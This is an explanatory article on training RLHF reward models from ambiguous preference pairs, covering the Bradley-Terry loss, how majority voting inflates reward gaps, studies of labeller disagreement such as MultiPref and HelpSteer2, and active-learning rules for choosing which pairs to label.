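# Training reward models on ambiguous preference pairs: active learning and adaptive margins

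## How a reward model learns from pairwise preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Chatbot developers train it on preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which is the language model users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

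Some labels are doubtful. The two responses may be about equally good, the labeller may have made a mistake, or different people may want different things. A reward model that treats every label as equally certain will learn distinctions that people do not really make, and a policy trained with that reward model will learn them too.

### From preference pairs to a policy

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by showing it good answers. Next they collect preference pairs and train the reward model, which is usually a copy of that language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one score. In the last step, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring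 responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a policy optimised too heavily for its scores drifts towards responses that score well but that people don't like.

Using a reward model is an indirect way to train a model, and developers can avoid it for some tasks. A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Other tasks have no such check. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which he put to two chatbots in 2025. There is no correct answer to which poem is better, as there is to "who is the president of the United States?" The same is true of personal advice, role-play and most creative writing.

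Comparing two poems is much easier than writing a good one, and it is also easier than giving each a score. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues write that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency than absolute ratings do, but that each comparison carries little information. A label records only that one response was preferred to another, and both may have been poor.

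### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is A's reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

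Only the difference enters the formula. Rewards of 2 and 1 make the same prediction as rewards of 102 and 101, so a reward of 7 means nothing until one knows what another response to the same prompt scored. The quantity to watch is therefore the reward gap: the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. (Many papers call this the margin, a word best kept for something else.)

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice this means minimising the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

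loss = −log σ(reward gap)

The loss is near zero when the model scores the preferred response well above the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model scores it well below. The table shows the loss for a few score differences. Its last column gives the average loss on a pair where 60 people in 100 choose A.

| A's reward minus B's | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B | Average loss, 60–40 split |
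|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.25 |

The last column is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. The Bradley-Terry model does not need clean labels. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, minimizing the loss moves the gap toward 0.41, and the loss at a gap of 3 is nearly twice the loss at 0.41.

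The model assumes that people's judgements are noisy. In one standard derivation, which Kaufmann and colleagues give, each response has a true worth, people perceive that worth with some random error, and they choose whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula. The model can therefore learn more from a slightly unreliable labeller than from one who never errs and so reveals only the order of the responses, because how often people pick the worse response shows how close the two are.

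### How practice loses the split

Finding out that a pair divides people 60 to 40 requires asking more than one person, but usually only one person labels each pair. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money.

Having only one label per pair does less damage when the model cannot tell similar pairs apart. Across thousands of such pairs, the labels will still split about 60 to 40, and the model will still settle near a gap of 0.41. But a large network often can tell the pairs apart. On any one pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, so training lowers the loss by fitting each label as though it were certain. Developers commonly train a reward model for only one pass through the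 data, and Lambert gives this sort of overfitting as the reason.

Collecting several labels per pair helps only if the developer records how they split. Suppose five people label each pair, each with a 60% chance of choosing A, and the developer records only the majority verdict. That verdict will be A about 68% of the time, so training will push the reward gap towards 0.77, almost double the correct value. Larger panels make this worse because the majority chooses A more often, and the target gap grows without limit. Majority voting is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it makes the reward model overconfident on pairs that people really disagree about.

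Developers also tend to discard labellers' ratings of preference strength, meaning how much better they found one response than the other. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that browses the web, let labellers distinguish "better" from "much better" but merged the two ratings before training. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale and also trained only on which response labellers preferred.

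### Why labels conflict

A 60–40 split can have quite different origins, and the right response to it depends on which one is at work.

In a near-tie, most people find the two responses about equally good. Lambert reproduces an example from his own use of ChatGPT, where the site asked him to choose between two answers with almost the same content. Any label on such a pair is nearly random, so a small reward gap is correct. Some labelling interfaces offer an "equally good" button for such pairs, which developers usually convert to a target of 50% for each response.

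In a diverging pair, people hold clear preferences that point in opposite directions. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and one reply briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking it, while the other warmly begins by acknowledging the stress. Half of a group might strongly prefer the first reply and half the second. The Bradley-Terry model would then assign the pair a gap of 0, as it would for two nearly identical replies, because it assumes that everyone perceives a single scale of quality with some noise. A gap of 0 therefore doesn't show whether people were indifferent or strongly divided. Kaufmann and colleagues write that such differences can be handled by learning each labeller's preferences separately or by learning the group's average, and they find the average more common.

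Near-ties and diverging pairs are both ambiguous because competent labellers would not reliably agree on how to label them. A labelling error is a wrong label on a pair that competent labellers would agree on. Tiredness and the order in which pairs arrive both cause errors. In the Bradley-Terry model, noise affects labels less as the gap between two responses grows, but a slip of attention can happen at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming that labellers choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better response at 95%, however large the gap.

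Labellers can also make errors without disagreeing. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. If all the labellers share that weakness, their labels will agree and the data will appear free of errors.

These causes overlap somewhat. Psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. If so, a labeller who would choose differently tomorrow has not clearly made a mistake on either day. The split alone also does not identify the cause. A gap of 0.41 may reflect careful labellers and two close responses, or careless labellers and two responses that are far apart. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, choices alone do not separate a labeller's precision from the scale of the rewards, so separating them requires some outside calibration.

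### Uncertainty that more labels remove, and uncertainty that they do not

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. Its training data may have contained no similar pairs, or it may have contained a thousand on which people divided evenly. Another label will teach the model much only in the first case.

Kaufmann and colleagues call the first sort of uncertainty epistemic and define it as the reducible part. The remainder is usually called aleatoric. For the 60–40 pair, ten labels give an estimate of the share of people who prefer A with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a thousand labels reduce that error to about 1.5 points. Almost no uncertainty about the share is left by then, but the next labeller still has a 40% chance of choosing B, however many labels are collected.

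The effect of collecting more labels depends on why labellers disagree. Repeated labelling corrects random errors by majority vote, but when two responses are nearly tied, it only confirms the tie. When labellers' preferences diverge, more labels of the same kind will not help, but information about who is asking or what they want the answer for might, because it may make much of the apparent randomness predictable. Whether uncertainty can be reduced therefore depends partly on what information the model receives.

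### DPO, and why the size of a gap matters

Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs directly. For any set of rewards and a given penalty for drifting from the starting policy, there is one best policy, and a formula connects the two (Lambert gives the full derivation). Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward that a policy implies: implicit reward = β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference model's probability of it). The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula omits a term that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy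 to reduce it, so everything above about gaps, single labels and majority votes applies to DPO too.

The same algebra shows how an inflated gap affects the policy. Under the optimal policy, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1, the correct gap of 0.41 for a 60–40 pair multiplies the odds by about 58, while the gap of 0.77 from the five-person majority multiplies them by about 2,100. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so these figures only indicate sensitivity, but a modest error in the gap can still become a large one in the policy.

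Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, does not measure any of this. It is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept back from training) on which the model scores the preferred response higher, by any amount. Two reward models with identical accuracy can train quite different policies, and a method can raise accuracy without improving anything the policy writes, so claims for any technique that adjusts reward gaps need checking against the trained policy.

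Most work on ambiguous pairs has focused on two remedies, active learning and adaptive margins. Active learning uses a formula called an acquisition rule to choose which pairs to have labelled, ranking them by how much the model is expected to learn from their labels. It targets reducible uncertainty, the kind that more labels can resolve, so a good rule avoids spending the budget on pairs that would stay split however many people labelled them.

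The other remedy subtracts a number, called the target margin, from the reward gap in the loss, so the model must learn a larger gap between the two responses. An adaptive margin varies from pair to pair and is typically large when one response is much better and small or zero when the choice is close.

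## Finding out why labellers disagree

Active learning and adaptive margins work well only if the developer knows why a pair is ambiguous, which a data set with one label per pair cannot show. The sensible first step is to collect several labels on each pair in a sample and read the pairs whose labels conflict.

### Collecting labels that can show a conflict

Labellers need a way to call two responses equal. If they have to pick a winner, two people with no preference will contradict each other half the time, and the pair will look divisive. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare a tie. Two judges gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, but they picked opposite winners on only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one judge picked a winner and the other declared a tie.

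It helps to sort the real conflicts if labellers also say how much better their preferred response is. Two slight preferences in opposite directions probably mean a near-tie, while two strong opposing preferences suggest a diverging pair. Everyone in the sample should also read the same instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered a standard measure of agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the labellers confirmed that the task had not changed.

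The developer then has to keep every label, because a small panel's majority vote is an unreliable measure of what people in general prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. A majority of three labellers will pick B 35% of the time, and the five-person majority described earlier will pick it 32% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, assuming that labellers choose independently and never call a tie.

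| People who prefer A | Majority of 3 picks B | Majority of 5 picks B | All 3 labellers agree | 4 labellers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 88% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 16% | 10% | 44% | 68% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% | 73% | 34% |

Whether a small panel agrees is weak evidence of how divided the public is on a pair. Three labellers will all agree a quarter of the time on a pair that divides the public evenly, and four labellers will disagree about a third of the time on a pair where nine people in ten prefer A. Ten labels on each of 200 pairs cost as much as single labels on 2,000. Ten labels are usually enough to distinguish a 90–10 pair from an even one, but not a 60–40 pair from an even one.

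This also affects how to interpret a reward model's pairwise accuracy. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on role-play, where taste matters a great deal, and settles disagreements among three trained annotators by majority vote. If people split 60 to 40 on some of the pairs in such a test, a reward model that always favours the more popular response will score only about 65% on those pairs.

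### Conflicts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets whose creators had collected several labels per pair but published only the combined result. With the creators' help, they released the individual labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses the data. The labellers, recruited through the online platform Prolific, could choose a response or call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. (Zhang and colleagues count 189 labellers, while *ResponseRank* gives 227.)

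HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labels each, from roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. The labellers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. The researchers also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the original release had left out.

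They counted a pair as conflicting if its labellers disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs conflict and 24% of HelpSteer2's do. The definition is wider than that of a diverging pair, because a pair conflicts even if one labeller significantly prefers A and another only slightly prefers B. Of the 500 pairs in the MultiPref test set, 178 conflict, but only 74 have both a labeller who significantly preferred A and one who significantly preferred B.

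The number of labellers also affects these rates. As the table above shows, if 90% of people favoured one side of every pair in a data set, a panel of four would split on 34% of the pairs and a panel of three on 27%. Panel size and the two ways of asking may explain some of the difference between 39% and 24%.

An agreement statistic is less sensitive to the size of the panel. The researchers used quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares how far apart two labellers' answers are with how far apart they would be by chance:

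κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers on the scale. "A significantly better" and "B significantly better" are four steps apart, so that disagreement counts sixteen times as much as the single step between a slight preference and a tie. The chance figure comes from pairing the labellers' answers at random, given how often each answer occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

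MultiPref's kappa is 0.268 and HelpSteer2's is 0.389. On an A-or-B question where both answers are equally common, those values would mean that two labellers agree on 63% and 69% of pairs respectively, compared with 50% by guessing. If labellers split 90 to 10 on every pair, kappa would be 0.64, so occasional dissent alone does not explain the conflicts.

A high kappa can also mislead if it comes from filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for the helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering removed untrusted labellers and kept only the three most similar labels out of up to five. Removing those labellers may well have removed mistakes, but keeping the three most similar labels raises agreement whatever the data contain. Among five A-or-B votes, at least three always match, so this step would produce perfect agreement even if the votes were random. The effect is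 weaker on a five-point scale, but it still raises agreement.

### Ten causes of conflict

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes by reading 100 randomly chosen conflicting pairs from each data set. They arrived at ten.

| Cause | What the labellers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
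| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
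| Errors | How much a faulty response's mistakes matter, or whether it has any | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both data sets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Underspecified tasks can cause sharper disagreement. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request, so the label shows only which one the labeller had in mind.

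Disagreements about safety, or about which of two refusals is better, are fairly common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. This is probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a data set that Anthropic built to test harmlessness. The mix of causes therefore depends on what users asked, so a developer can't apply these percentages to a different product.

A conflicting pair can have several causes. The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average conflicting pair has about 1.6 causes. The percentages are rough because, with 100 pairs, a share of 20% could easily be 12% to 28% in the full data set. To check the list of causes, three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each data set. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is moderate agreement, so people can be expected to differ fairly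 often about why labellers disagreed.

### Reward models do not notice the conflict

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether ordinary reward models treat conflicting pairs differently from other pairs. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, they trained one version of a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual label as a separate example. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. The table gives the averages. A pair is "sharply conflicting" if each response had a labeller who significantly preferred it.

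| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most labellers called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Conflicting | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Sharply conflicting | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model is as confident about conflicting pairs as about agreed ones. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, and the gap is slightly larger for the sharpest conflicts. Some confidence is justified, because labellers may have split three to one on a conflicting pair, which would justify a gap of about 1.1. But the gaps should not be largest for the pairs on which labellers disagree most strongly.

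Training on all the labels lowers the figures for conflicting and agreed pairs alike. This corrects some of the overconfidence that majority voting causes, but it does not teach the model which pairs labellers disagree on.

The models do give smaller score gaps to ties, probably because the responses in a near-tie resemble each other and a network can detect that from the text. In both diverging pairs and pairs with a clear winner, the responses usually differ in some obvious way, such as length or willingness to answer. A single score does not show which of these large differences labellers disagree about.

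A small reward gap is therefore a poor detector of diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5. Their ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two data sets. Two much larger public models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, so size did not help. Their models that predict a distribution of scores for each response reached 0.58 to 0.65. Anyone who uses small gaps to find pairs that divide people will mostly find near-ties, or pairs the model has not learned to judge.

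Language models that act as judges also often pick a winner when labellers disagree, which matters because developers often use them to compute win rates. On MultiPref, a judge using a popular evaluation prompt picked a winner on 74% of conflicting pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%. The researchers also read the 50 prompts they had ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Where the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, the judge always preferred the response that complied. A policy can therefore score higher or lower on such a benchmark depending on which side it takes on a question that divides people.

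### Asking the same person twice

Differences between people cannot explain why a labeller contradicts their own earlier choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices on the same preference pairs. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

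They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a response "much better", and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changed answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals, since the scale allowed that answer. It is plausible that strong preferences are more consistent than slight ones, but with so few comparisons, the 15-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs.

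The 68% self-agreement in the memory study is lower than the agreement between different labellers in *TaP* (2025), which was nearly 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons. The tasks were different, and the memory study had selected pairs that differed substantially in their use of personal details, where a person may well have trouble choosing. But if the people labelling a data set match their own earlier choices only about two-thirds of the time, that inconsistency is enough to explain a large share of the conflicts between them.

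Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where people contradicted themselves. They found 44 in which one person rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report. One participant, for example, scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

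These figures don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for being contradictory. The cases also involve scores rather than comparisons, and people may use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next without changing which response they prefer. I don't think the greeting is evidence that people lack preferences about things that matter.

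The same paper also reports that in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This noise does not average out as the data set grows, because it pushes the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

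### When experts disagree

Better-qualified labellers may still disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored each response alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

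The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for fair agreement. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD, so agreement was weaker where a bad response could do more harm.

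The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that they gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

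Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different and defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their ratings represents nobody's view. The interviews support this, but the problem is probably smaller for preference pairs than for ratings. Much of the disagreement arises because some raters are stricter than others. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 lowers the intraclass correlation, but if the same rater compared two responses, the strictness would cancel out and most pairs would be ties on that factor.

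The disagreement over boundaries might also disappear if the instructions said whether a response must identify itself as coming from an AI. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such cases separately, since people who attach different meanings to a word such as "helpful" may each apply it with perfect consistency, and the remedy is to fix the question. But a stricter rule would leave whoever writes the instructions, rather than the labellers, to decide whether the reminder is good for patients.

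### How much of it is error?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends removing noise from inattention and unclear guidelines, and keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to such differences, and report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes this to mean that fewer than a quarter are pure error.

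The evidence does not fully support that reading. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the labellers. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement, even one caused by a labeller clicking the wrong button. The "errors" in the list are mainly mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, that labellers missed or weighed differently. The list has no category for labellers who did not read to the end. A useful control would be to mix in pairs on which all labellers agreed, without telling readers which pairs those are, and count how often readers find a difference in verbosity in them too.

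The best evidence that labelling errors are mixed in with genuine disagreements comes from a related task. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and marked whether each reason made sense.

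On 37.6% of the items, annotators reviewing the labels rejected at least one that they themselves had given. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers dropped these labels as mistakes, and to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted. Real variation remained, with an average of 1.28 acceptable labels per item at the end. Some of the rejections may also have been changes of mind, since the annotators had just read other people's arguments. The share of error is probably smaller in preference data, because whether one sentence follows from another is a more factual matter than which poem is nicer, but the taxonomy does not show how much smaller.

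Some also attribute the contradictions to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and content of the prompt, which carelessness alone would not explain. Inattention may still contribute, because people can pass an attention check and later skim a long response.

Relabelling can separate these explanations if it includes both the original labellers and new ones. A developer would take a sample of conflicting pairs, add some that everyone agreed on, and send them back to the original labellers after a few weeks. The form should hide the earlier choices and reverse the order of the responses, so that anyone who habitually picks the first response will contradict their earlier choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a check like this for ratings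 of how similar two responses are. That check also includes pairs of identical responses to catch people who are not reading.

Suppose each labeller leans towards one response in a pair and chooses it 80% of the time. A labeller asked twice will give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If everyone leans the same way, two different labellers will also agree 68% of the time, and all the disagreement is noise. If half lean each way, two different labellers will agree only 50% of the time, so a diverging pair shows an 18-point gap between agreement with oneself and agreement with others. On a near-tie, where people have no leaning, both rates will be close to 50%. Careless labellers can be identified because they will also change their answers on pairs that everyone else finds easy.

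The repeat test cannot catch a stable mistake, because a labeller who is always taken in by confident wrong answers will make the same choice next month and look like someone with a firm preference. For those pairs, the developer needs either the other half of the Weber-Genzel procedure, in which people give their reasons and then review them, or someone to check the facts.

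## Choosing which pairs to have labelled

Most developers choose pairs for labelling at random, so they spend much of their budget on comparisons that barely improve the reward model. Active learning is meant to avoid that waste, but the pairs with the most uncertain predictions include some on which people will never agree, and a simple acquisition rule can keep selecting such pairs for labelling indefinitely.

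### The active-learning loop

An active-learning run alternates between labelling and training:

1. The developer builds a pool of unlabelled pairs, usually by sampling several responses to each prompt.
2. The acquisition rule scores every pair in the pool, using the current reward model.
3. Labellers compare the responses in the highest-scoring pairs.
4. The developer adds the new labels to the old ones and retrains the reward model.
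5. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran this loop with 500 prompts per round and ten responses to each prompt. Ten responses make 45 possible pairs, so each round had 22,500 candidate pairs, of which between 125 and 1,000 were labelled.

Developers label in batches because retraining after every label would keep labellers waiting. But if a rule scores each pair separately, the fifty highest-scoring pairs may be fifty versions of the same comparison. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by updating the rule's record of what it has covered after each pick, before any label arrives, so that the next pick has to be different. Shen and colleagues found that their best rules did better with small batches and frequent retraining. This was practical because their reward model was a small network that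 took embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts) as input, and retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

### How much one label teaches

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can estimate how informative a label should be before collecting it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, r = w · φ, where φ lists the features and w their weights. A feature might be length or politeness, although in a neural network the features are the inputs to its last layer. If d is response A's features minus response B's, the probability that a labeller picks A is p = σ(w · d).

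The derivation is easiest with a single feature. Let y be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 if they pick B. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is (y − p)d. A steep slope means that the label pulls hard on the estimate of w. At the true weight the slope averages zero, so statisticians measure its typical size by its average square, known as the Fisher information. Since the variance of y is p(1 − p), this gives:

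information from one label = p(1 − p) × d²

Information from separate labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how the information depends on the gap between the two rewards. The last column assumes one feature with a weight of 1, so d equals the gap.

| Gap | Share choosing the better response | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) × d² |
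|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

For a given difference in features, labelling a pair with a reward gap of 4 provides about a fourteenth as much information as labelling a pair with a gap of 0, because the label is easy to predict. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result would teach us little about either player.

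The other factor, d², is small when the two responses are similar. If they differ only by a comma, people split evenly between them, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but d is almost zero and so is the information. With a single feature, the product p(1 − p)d² peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people choose the better response.

With many features, two responses can differ greatly and still tie. For example, a warm but vague reply and a curt but precise one might have a gap of 0. Labels on such pairs show how much precision people will give up for warmth. The ideal pair under this formula has large feature differences that nearly cancel out.

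With several features, the information is a matrix, the sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over all the labelled pairs, which measures how well the labels cover each way responses can differ. A "D-optimal" rule picks the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Suppose the features are length and politeness, and the developer can have two pairs labelled, each with p = 0.5 and a difference of 2 in one feature. If both pairs differ in length, the determinant is 0, because neither label gives any information about politeness. If one pair differs in length and the other in politeness, the determinant is 1.

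### Why plain uncertainty sampling wastes labels

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as a common acquisition rule. It picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain under the reward model, which are those with a predicted probability closest to 50%. The rule maximises p(1 − p) but ignores d, so a pair that differs only by a comma scores as high as a pair with a real trade-off.

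Uncertainty sampling also ignores how much the model has already learned, so pairs that resemble a known tie still get the highest possible score after a thousand labels. Labelling pairs that are slightly off an even split is almost as wasteful. It takes about 90 labels to show with 95% confidence which response most annotators prefer when the split is 60–40, but about 9,600 when it is 51–49, where the answer hardly matters.

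An ensemble can help to tell a known tie from a lack of data. The developer trains several reward models, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and compares their predictions. If every model gives A a 50% chance of winning, the average is 50%. If half of them say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is also 50%. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, is the same for both averages:

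H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so H(0.5) = 1 bit

The expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty that the individual models would have anyway:

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of the models' own H

| The models' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of each model | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
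| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the models are confidently split over which response is better, either label counts heavily against half of them, whereas if they all predict 50%, neither label favours one model over another. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) ranks pairs by how much their labels are expected to help distinguish between the models.

The calculation assumes that the models disagree because they lack data, but a large network can break that assumption by fitting every label as though it were certain. If each model trains on a different sample, and the labels on some type of diverging pair conflict, some models may learn one group's preference and some the other's. Their disagreement then looks like a lack of data, so the rule selects more pairs of that type for labelling, and the new labels will conflict too.

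Zhang and colleagues found that reward models do not give diverging pairs especially small reward gaps. Uncertainty sampling will therefore mostly select near-ties, and the diverging pairs it does select will look like ordinary ones.

### Labelling pairs whose winner is unclear

Researchers disagree about how large a gap to look for. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs. They want a reward model that picks the right winner for every pair in the pool, so once the winner of a pair is clear, estimating its gap more precisely doesn't help.

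Their rule puts a confidence interval around each estimated gap and calculates how much further the interval has to shrink before it excludes zero:

score = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 already has a clear winner and scores −1. A pair at 0.3 ± 0.8 scores 0.5, so it goes to a labeller first, even though its interval is narrower.

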